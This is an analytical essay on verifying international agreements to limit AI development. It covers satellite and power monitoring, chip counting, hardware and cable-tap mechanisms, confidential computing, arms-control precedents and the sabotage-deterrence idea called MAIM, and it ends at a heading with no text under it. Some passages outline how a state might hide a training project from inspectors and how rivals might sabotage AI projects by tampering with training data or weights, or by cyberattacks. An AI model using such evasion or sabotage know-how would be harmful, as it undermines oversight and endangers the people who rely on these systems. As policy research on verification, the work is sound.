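Two states that both prefer mutual restraint may still race if neither can tell what the other is doing. Restraint therefore depends heavily on verification, the methods a state uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. Some of these methods are decades old and need nobody's permission, while others exist only as designs.

### What there is to find, and how soon

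A state could cheat on an AI agreement by building a secret data center, using a declared one for a forbidden training run, or letting researchers there quietly work on banned methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect secret data centers and forbidden training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) adds that states would want to know what the resulting AI systems can do.

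An agreement might forbid any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts usually use as a unit of AI hardware, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. About 2,900 H100s, which could fit in a warehouse, could repeat a 2024 run in 100 days, drawing about 4 megawatts including cooling. A run 100 times larger would need about 290,000 chips to finish in the same time and would draw 400 megawatts, as much electricity as a city uses. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so it is unclear which size of project an inspector would need to find.

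A state also has to detect a rival's project early enough to respond. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is the time a skilled person would need, and the tasks are mostly software work. Public models have reached at most 27 hours, or three to four working days. If a secret project started there and kept up that pace for six months before anyone noticed, it would reach about 86 hours, or about two working weeks.

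A hidden project would probably be slower, because it would have fewer chips. In *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, Larsen (2026) estimates that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the computing power would be six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio applied to METR's trend, which is a big assumption, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by only about a fifth in six undetected months.

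The faster a cheat could take the lead, the better detection must be. In Gan's example from the previous section, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Suppose the leader needs three months to confirm a warning and act on it. That leaves nine months to notice the cheating, so catching four cheats in five requires about a 16% chance of detection each month. After a two-year mutual pause, the follower needs only 5.7 months to catch up. That leaves 2.7 months to notice, and the required chance rises to about 45% a month. An inspection system that was good enough when the agreement began could therefore be inadequate two years later, even if it still worked as well as before.

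### Satellites and power use

States can see some of what a rival is building without its permission by using national technical means, which are their own tools for observing from outside, such as satellites and intercepted signals. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data center needs a lot of cooling equipment and shows up in infrared images. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments say about their nuclear sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tries the same approach on data centers, because public information about them is often incomplete.

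The optimists' best evidence is that outsiders can already estimate the computing capacity of the largest data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An intelligence agency, which also has better satellites and intercepted signals, should be able to do at least as well.

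A data center's purpose is harder to see. A picture of Horinger does not show whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers, and Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. Power use helps somewhat, because it limits how much computation a site can do. But Huawei's best chips do less computation per unit of electricity than Nvidia's, so an analyst who misidentified the chips would also misjudge the amount of computation. Wasil and colleagues think such estimates may catch only large violations.

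A determined government could also hide the signs. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it might build its data center underground, pump the waste heat into a lake, or put the data center inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment attracts no attention.

### Counting chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider tracking chips more promising than hunting for secret data centers. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and the newest generation requires lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors who knew how many of these machines a factory had could estimate the maximum number of chips it could produce. They could then compare that number with the chips they found in declared data centers and ask where the rest had gone.

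The weak point is the existing stock of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, added up China's legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing power rented abroad, and reached a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk piece started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and reached almost the same total, although the two analysts had not consulted each other.

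The estimates agree, but their margins of error are wide. The second assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment, but gives a plausible range of 10% to 30%. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. ChinaTalk is confident of its figure only to within a factor of ten. An error of even one million chips would be more than three times the number needed for the large training run described above.

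Smuggling explains much of the uncertainty. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the nonprofit C4ADS found chips reaching China through research institutes, Southeast Asian middlemen and layers of shell companies. The article also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. Even the Chinese government may find some of these chips hard to locate, so it could declare every chip it knew about and still appear to be cheating.

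Purchase records do reveal some of this. Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* describes a review of about 3,800 public Chinese procurement documents. The review found around 500 cases between 2019 and 2025 in which military units sought Nvidia products, often a single server with eight chips, though some of the purchases may not have gone through. Analysts could find even such small orders because the buyers published their requests, which a secret superintelligence project would not do.

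Some of the relevant chips are outside China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their computing power from data centers abroad. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, and the figure fell at least partly because ChinaTalk used a new model. An inspector who visited every data center in China would miss these chips. The United States now requires a license to supply data centers abroad that rent Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. If the government enforces this rule, large rentals should be easier to trace.

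### Spies and whistleblowers

An engineer can explain the purpose of a training run, which satellite images can't show. Wasil and colleagues want governments to offer informants money, legal protection and secure ways to report. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected through their information. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds received $83 million.

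Whistleblowing would probably work less well between rival states, since an engineer who informed on a secret military project would risk prison or worse. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a government could cut its employees off from inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy. A secret project would also hire as few people as possible. As AI systems do more of the research, it will need fewer staff, so fewer people might talk.

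Spies may see more, but probably not equally on both sides. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report warning that existing weaknesses could doom an American superintelligence project from the start. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate because the state can watch its own citizens closely. China's leading companies release many of their models openly, but a secret project would release nothing. In a trust dilemma this imbalance hurts China too, because American officials who cannot see enough to be confident may race, even if Beijing can see that they have kept the agreement.

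Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods will make up for one another's gaps. If three methods each had a 50% chance of finding a secret data center, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But the failures may not be independent, because a state can design one site to evade several methods. A buried data center beside a power plant, filled with domestically made chips, could escape infrared cameras, energy readings and customs records.

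### Inside a declared data center

Inspectors with access can learn much more. They could check the chips' serial numbers against a list, look for tampering and read logs of what the chips have done. The New START treaty allowed American and Russian inspectors 18 visits a year, during which they could count the warheads on deployed missiles. Under the earlier START I, they monitored some facilities continuously. Computation is harder to inspect than warheads because a chip training a forbidden model looks like a chip doing permitted work.

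Devices on the chips could help show where the chips are and how they are used. A chip could prove its location by using a secret key to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometers away. The key needs strong protection, as Scher and Thiergart discuss, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes devices that could report how much computation a job used, which training techniques it involved and how the chips were connected. The connections matter because training the most advanced models requires very fast links between chips.

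Wasil and colleagues see a precedent in graphics cards that Nvidia began selling in 2021, which slowed down when they detected that they were being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By 2022 miners had software that got around the limit, and a government would have far greater resources than the miners had.

Chips already in use have none of these devices, so some researchers propose monitoring the cables instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a system with taps on every wire into and out of a data center. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. An auditor can later pick some of the fingerprints and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking.

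Random checks of this kind can be effective. If auditors examine 1% of a data center's computations, a cheat who needs 500 forbidden ones has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice. That assumes auditors can recognize a forbidden computation, which may be difficult. Developers improve models partly by letting them attempt many problems and training them on the successful attempts. Most of that work is running the model, just as a customer would. A state could generate the attempts at a declared site and do the training at a small hidden one.

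Limits on data transfer speeds would hinder such a scheme. A full update to a trillion-parameter model can be about a terabyte, which would take more than a day to send at 10 megabytes a second, whereas ordinary training updates the model every few seconds. But developers are finding ways to train with much less communication, so a limit that works today may be too loose in a few years.

These systems are at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, invites critics to find flaws in its design before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. The engineering company Amodo Design has tested a way to prove that a rack of chips has had its memory wiped, which would stop a cheat from building a forbidden model little by little. The wipe apparently took about 24 hours and missed more than 100 terabytes. The Institute for Progress (IFP)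 wants an American consortium of government and industry to build a fully verifiable data center, and it wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring AI computation.

The optimists do not claim that the tools are ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still concludes that states could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. That seems plausible for training runs at declared sites. But AI may change a great deal in those years, and a government that starts building the tools only after a crisis begins will not have them in time.

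Forbidden research is probably the hardest thing to detect. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict certain kinds of research as well as large training runs. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Inspectors could interview researchers and read their code, but a state might move the work to an organization not registered as an AI developer. An experiment with a banned idea may need only a few dozen chips for an afternoon. Inspectors thorough enough to find it would also learn many legitimate secrets, which gives governments a reason to refuse inspections.

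### The scheme in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is the most detailed attempt to combine these methods. It describes what the group thinks governments should do rather than what it expects them to do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies in several countries continue to improve their systems under shared rules, so the slowdown is not a moratorium.

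Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains its verification scheme in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments order the few AI chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, and both send auditors to the factories. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", which the other side may inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first installations would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center.

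AI companies would also have to publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, told Axios that they should be open about "everything but the model weights", according to *First look*. Publishing would make it harder to pass off banned research as ordinary work, because outside experts could check a company's claims about its work.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander reports that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the governments would not have to find every chip for the agreement to work.

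Larsen's estimate gives a rough way to test this claim. It describes a single tenfold cut in computing power, which makes progress six times slower. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, an assumption that goes well beyond the estimate, a project with 1.5% of the chips would be about 26 times slower than one with all of them. An intelligence explosion that would take a year at full power would then take the secret project 26 years, or between 10 and 44 years across Larsen's interval. If it would take only six months at full power, the range falls to between 5 and 22 years, and at the low end the secret project would finish in the mid-2030s, well before the scenario's planned date of 2040.

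The size of the hidden stock is also uncertain. If China began diverting chips one year before the deal, the AI Futures Project estimates that it would hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval). A government that saw an agreement coming could start sooner. Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, says members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

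A secret project might also steal a model instead of training its own. The scenario assumes that by January 2030 the permitted developers are confident they can keep their model weights from being stolen. If they were wrong, even a small number of hidden chips could run a copy of the world's best model, and the number of years calculated above would fall. Publishing research creates a similar problem, because a secret project can use it too.

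### What a count of chips can miss

Arnold argues that computing power, chips and data centers are poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence, because a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter just as much. Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had cost much less to develop than comparable American ones. The surprise was partly due to inattention, since DeepSeek had described the model underlying R1 in a public paper a month earlier. If analysts can overlook a published advance, they will find a secret one much harder to spot.

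Arnold was writing about MAIM, in which states would observe each other mainly by spying. Inspections of data centers and factories could address some of these objections, such as the fear that spying would raise tensions, but they would help less with interpreting the evidence. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

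Such mistakes can matter even when the evidence is fairly good. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating, then sees a warning sign that appears in 90% of cases of cheating and 10% of innocent cases. The chance of cheating rises to about 32%. The rival is still probably innocent, but the government's confidence that the rival is complying has fallen to 68%. That is below the 82% required in the earlier example, so the government should now race. If the sign had not appeared, its confidence would have been over 99%.

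A missile launch is much easier to interpret than a warning about AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong critique, notes that radar stations can detect a launch and that each nuclear power knows the others can too. It compares a warning about AI to learning of a missile launch from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing.

Arnold also worries that if an intelligence explosion took days, even a correct warning could come too late, and that a state could spread a project over many sites. Split across 100 sites, the 290,000-chip training run described above would draw about 4 megawatts at each, which is unremarkable for an industrial building. The sites would have to exchange updates, which slows training and creates traffic that a spy might intercept. But a state that cares more about secrecy than speed may accept the delay. Counting chips at the factory works better than satellites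 for detecting a dispersed project, because it does not depend on where the chips end up.

Better algorithms also threaten that count, because they reduce the number of chips a cheat has to hide. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost about 0.04 cents, an even steeper fall.

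However, these figures measure the cost of using a model, not the hardware needed to train one. Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and because developers train small models to imitate large ones, but someone has to build the large ones first. The benchmarks test abilities that AI already has, so they provide little evidence of how quickly superintelligence would become cheap.

The difference greatly affects how long an agreement could last. If the hardware needed for training also shrank 13-fold a year, the run that needs 290,000 chips today would need about 1,700 in two years. If it shrank threefold a year, getting down to 1,700 chips would take nearly five years. Alexander accepts that verification fails once someone can train a dangerous system on the kind of hardware a university has. *AI 2040* therefore slows research on algorithms and relies mostly on additional chips for progress.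 Larsen mentions a variant that would limit chips instead and be easier to enforce.

Neither version solves the problem if someone finds an extremely efficient algorithm anyway. In the discussion after the scenario's launch, one participant asked what would keep an agreement stable if both governments knew such an algorithm and could run it without the other finding out. Each government would have to be so afraid of losing control that it held back regardless of what its rival did, as in the outcome Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony.

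## Whether states would accept the inspection that assurance requires

Inspectors able to catch a secret superintelligence project would also learn secrets that a rival might use, such as how the inspected state trains its best models and where its armed forces keep their chips. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets, the transparency-security trade-off, is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

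### A floor and a ceiling for inspection

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why there are so few treaties, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. States refuse because the inspectors would also learn things a rival could exploit. An agreement therefore has to give inspectors enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than that limit allows, no agreement is possible.

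Their model gives a formula for the floor. Let *λ* be the chance that a cheat obtains the banned weapon in a given period, and *τ* the chance that inspectors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let *G* be what the cheat gains by succeeding rather than being punished, and *S* the most that the agreement can offer it for complying. Leaving out the cost of the attempt and the discounting of future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

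*λ* + (1 − *λ*)*τ* ≥ *λG*/*S*.

The left side is the chance that cheating ends the agreement, either because the new weapon appears or because inspectors find the project first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is five times *S*. If a cheat has a 10% chance of success in each period, inspectors must catch at least 44% of attempts, and if the chance is 15%, they must catch at least 71%. Suppose also that any inspection able to catch more than 60% would reveal too much. The two states can then make a deal at 10% but not at 15%, so a technology that advances faster than expected can rule out an agreement even when the inspectors are just as good and the secrets just as sensitive.

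Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of a state for which assurance required more inspection than it could safely accept. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs but also protected Saddam himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between assurance and security. That is hard to establish, because the US government already wanted Saddam gone, but the case does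 show how a state that has stopped its weapons programs can still appear to be hiding them.

A state may also refuse inspection to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of land and air forces partly because its military stocks were dangerously low. It feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise of protection if the French found out. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. A country that has exaggerated its progress in AI would have the same reason as Britain to refuse inspection.

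### Two tests for a technology

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain this with two properties of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, inspectors need more access. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more inspectors will see that has nothing to do with the treaty.

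Vaynman and Volpe applied both tests to 24 military technologies, with these typical results:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements, with several ways to check them | Warships: agreements that rely on spying or limited inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

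Nuclear technology is the encouraging case, because states already accept inspection of it. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and satellites can't show which. States let inspectors in because nuclear plants are separate from most other industry, and inspecting them reveals little about the rest of the armed forces.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone, because its purpose lies in code that nobody can see from outside and it will have uses throughout the economy and the armed forces. They suggest that states instead agree on rules for using such technologies, and accept that they can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That might work for drones, but it would be little use against a superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive military advantage, because the victim might no longer be able to respond.

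Katzke and Futerman accept this verdict for AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. In 2024 they argued that a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centers, filled with recognizable chips. It would also not be integrated into the economy, since no economy can depend on a system that does not yet exist. States could protect most of their secrets by keeping the computers that train such a system separate from those that run military AI. They acknowledged that the project would be harder to recognize if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

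### The exception in 2026

The exception looks weaker now. The leading AI companies train new models, serve customers and automate their own research, often in the same data centers, so a very large site is no longer a sign of an unusual project. An AI agent that improves a training program for its own developer does much the same kind of computation as one that repairs software for a customer, and an inspector would have to read the work to tell them apart. Running models has also become more important relative to training them, as *Verification for International AI Governance* noted in 2025, because newer models reason at length before they answer.

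A more basic problem with Katzke and Futerman's claim about integration is that it concerns the finished superintelligence, while inspectors would examine the project that might produce it. The chips, code and engineers on that project already matter a great deal to the economy. Inspectors could learn a company's most valuable training methods and perhaps the private data of its customers, which include governments. By Vaynman and Volpe's tests, a superintelligence project run inside an ordinary AI company is now close to the dead zone.

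However, the difficulty of monitoring a technology can change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its spacecraft and missiles. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos while space rockets were on well-known launch pads, and the superpowers agreed to limits without inspections. Better satellites also helped, and Coe and Vaynman consider them the more important cause.

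Governments could require companies to train their most advanced models at dedicated sites and to serve customers and the armed forces from others. The training sites would then be more like nuclear plants, which are hard to interpret from outside but safe enough to open to inspectors. Companies would lose the freedom to move chips between tasks as demand changes, and automated research would still need a site of its own.

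A broader ban would be simpler to check. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have limited mechanized armies by banning all motor vehicles, which would have spared inspectors from judging which ones were military. The cost to the economy would have been absurd. A moratorium on all large training runs is a milder version of the same idea. Inspectors would not have to judge the purpose of each run, and companies could keep selling their existing models but would give up better ones.

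Katzke and Futerman also argue that avoiding a race is worth so much that states would accept losing some secrets. This is plausible for minor secrets. But the belief that superintelligence is decisive makes inspection more dangerous as well as making an agreement attractive. If the belief is right, the methods for building superintelligence are a state's most valuable secrets, and the frontrunner has more of them to lose.

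### Missiles and germs

Two Cold War treaties show what inspection can add. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Their mobile launchers could evade satellites, so each side wanted inspectors on the ground.

The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors could have entered factories that held secrets such as stealth technology. In the second round of talks, the Americans designed a narrower system. Inspectors would watch a single missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but not how the permitted ones worked. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals were hiding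 waste and incompetence more than military strength. Both sides knew the new system might miss some violations, but Coe and Vaynman credit it with making the treaty possible.

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Inspectors can supply evidence, but a government has to be willing to use it, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The delay from 2014 to 2019 fits that complaint.

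The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. The great powers accepted this partly because they did not think secret violations would seriously threaten them. President Nixon reportedly said that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". Later attempts to add inspections failed in part because inspectors would have had to examine the civilian biotechnology industry and might have learned its trade secrets.

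The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

The comparison favors inspection but can't prove that inspection made the difference. Missiles are large and easy to count, whereas germs for a weapon can be grown in the same equipment as germs for a vaccine. In 1987 the Soviet Union also had a leader who wanted better relations with the West. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home can lead states that expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification, which suggests that timing may matter as well as technology.

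Chips, like missiles, are physical objects made in a few factories, so a treaty limiting them could resemble the INF Treaty. Research on algorithms is more like biology. The Biological Weapons Convention is also a poor model for anyone who accepts the premise of decisive advantage, because states signed it believing they could survive if others cheated. They considered chemical weapons more useful in war, so they settled how to verify a ban before agreeing to one, which took decades.

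### Checking a computation without seeing it

The INF sensor answered one question and kept other secrets safe. Some researchers want to do the same for AI with software that confirms a fact about a computation without revealing the model or its data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Ben Harack and 26 coauthors, describes how this might work between, say, China and the United States:

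1. China trains a model in its own data center. Trusted hardware there fingerprints the data and programs, as the cable taps described earlier do, and sends the United States only the resulting codes.
2. Later, China loads the real records into a neutral data center that both countries have built and guard together. Computers there check that the records match the codes.
3. The United States loads its tests, which China can't read in full. This prevents China from preparing a model that passes the tests while breaking the rules.
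4. The computers run the tests and release only the results, for example that no training run exceeded the agreed limit. They then delete the records.

Either the chips themselves or simpler network devices, such as the cable taps, could produce the codes. Some advanced chips already have "confidential computing", a feature that hides data even from the machine's operator and can prove which program ran. If both methods ran side by side, a cheat would have to defeat both.

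If this worked perfectly, it would remove the ceiling on inspection at declared sites. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always make a deal when inspection reveals only whether they are complying, because they can make inspection as thorough as they need, however tempting it is to cheat. Even an imperfect version could help. In the invented example above, a state whose rival has a 15% chance of success needs inspection that catches 71% of attempts. Raising the ceiling from 60% to 75% would make an agreement possible again.

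The design also does not rely on the features that Katzke and Futerman thought would make a superintelligence project easy to recognize. Harack et al. assume that developers can train across many sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armed forces use AI for secret work.

### What is ready and what is not

The study rates several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them:

| Agreement | If states began today (2025) | After five years of serious effort |
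|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Rules for computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Detecting and handling AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An agreement on superintelligence would depend mostly on rules for computation in data centers. Some chips already support confidential computing. Engineers might need only several months of focused work to design, build and install the network devices, though it is still unclear how hard or expensive this would be on a large scale. New security features inside the chips would take several years to spread, and a rival might never trust them, because nobody can check the full structure of a finished chip without destroying it. States would have to start installing the whole system at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before it could be fully working.

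Security may take the longest to achieve. According to the study, experts did not believe any civilian AI data center could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and securing one to that level would take years. Measurements of a chip's power use can leak data even when confidential computing is on. A security flaw would matter more here than in ordinary inspection, because a human inspector can take away only what he sees and remembers, while a thief who broke into the neutral data center might copy an entire model.

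There has been some progress. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data from more than one organization without revealing the data. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. He writes that a more complete system still needs a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Baker (2025) likewise finds in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states can't confidently verify rules on large-scale AI until researchers make significant progress on open technical problems.

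Some difficulties would remain even if the hardware were secure. The computers can check only rules that someone has turned into a software test. A limit on the size of training runs is easy to turn into a test, but a ban on research that might lead to superintelligence is not. The scheme also cannot fully verify AI systems that use the internet, because they can exchange data with computers outside the inspected site. Many research agents now use the internet, so an agreement might have to confine them to closed networks. The scheme also covers only computers that a state has declared, so finding hidden ones would depend on satellites, spies and chip records.

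Governments may also want a delay between a computation and its inspection, so that any leaked secrets would be out of date. But a state that was cheating could use that delay to get ahead, and other states may have only a few months to respond.

The neutral data center would need staff and guards whom both countries trust. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party as one way to ease the trade-off, but warn that a rival might infiltrate the third party, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Two capable governments watching the same building might prevent infiltration, or each might suspect the other of it.

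If the technology became trustworthy, it would also make a refusal easier to interpret. Saddam had a reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces even after he had suspended his weapons programs. A government that rejected a test that could reveal only whether it was complying would have fewer innocent explanations for refusing.

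## Restraint through the threat of sabotage

States that cannot agree on inspections might still hold back if each expected the others to sabotage any project that came too close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

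Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state watching a rival get ahead will expect the rival either to lose control of its superintelligence or to keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Both outcomes threaten the state's survival, so it will try to disable the project before the rival finishes. A rival that foresees this has little reason to begin. They also think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Sabotage does not depend on promises, and it could produce restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, where trusting the rival does not help.

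### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. *Espionage.* Agents read developers' messages and learn what to target. A single undisclosed flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most companies.
2. *Covert sabotage.* Insiders tamper with training data or model weights, and hackers make chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so the developers may not notice.
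3. *Open cyberattacks.* Hackers delete code or shut down a data center's cooling or power supply.
4. *Physical strikes.* Missiles hit data centers or the power plants that supply them.
5. *Wider hostilities.* The attacker strikes many data centers or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues expect hacking to be enough, without missile strikes.

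They also argue that a state could not easily protect its project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it, and rivals would have years to sabotage its construction.

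### Keeping the threat from starting a war

A standoff like this could easily escalate, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to stabilize it. Governments would tell one another which actions they might take and in what order, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would also build large data centers far from cities, develop better cyberweapons to avoid needing missiles, and keep advanced chips away from regimes too reckless to deter.

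They would also agree not to fortify their data centers. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Finally, they would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that would help them tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. The inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a site is complying.

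In its most stable form, MAIM therefore looks much like a verified agreement with sabotage as the penalty for cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to hold until states have something better, and do not expect it to last for decades.

The advice to stay vulnerable conflicts with another part of their strategy, protecting model weights from terrorists. To follow both, a company would need security good enough to stop a terrorist group but not Chinese intelligence. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, argues that someone who favors MAIM should not want American companies to reach the highest level of computer security, because rivals could then neither see what the companies were doing nor stop it without missiles. Security officials seem unlikely to agree to that.

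### A prediction and a proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as the situation the great powers are already in and as a policy they should adopt. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they likewise expect MAIM to become the default but add that it will work only if the United States makes its position on rivals' projects clear. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that Hendrycks and colleagues mix the two claims. A defender of MAIM who replied to them online granted that the MAIM paper could have been clearer. The defender described large AI projects as vulnerable today and states as having reasons to attack them, and separately recommended that states keep the projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

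MAIM is only partly convincing as a description of how states behave now. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis asks why states do not already threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects, apart from controlling exports. The most likely reason is that no government yet believes a rival is close to a decisive advantage. If so, MAIM is a forecast of what governments would do once they believed a rival was that close. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, concludes from this that MAIM works only if the main powers already believe in it. A government that had never taken the idea seriously would not be deterred, and would learn of the threat only after its data center was sabotaged.

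### Where the nuclear comparison fails

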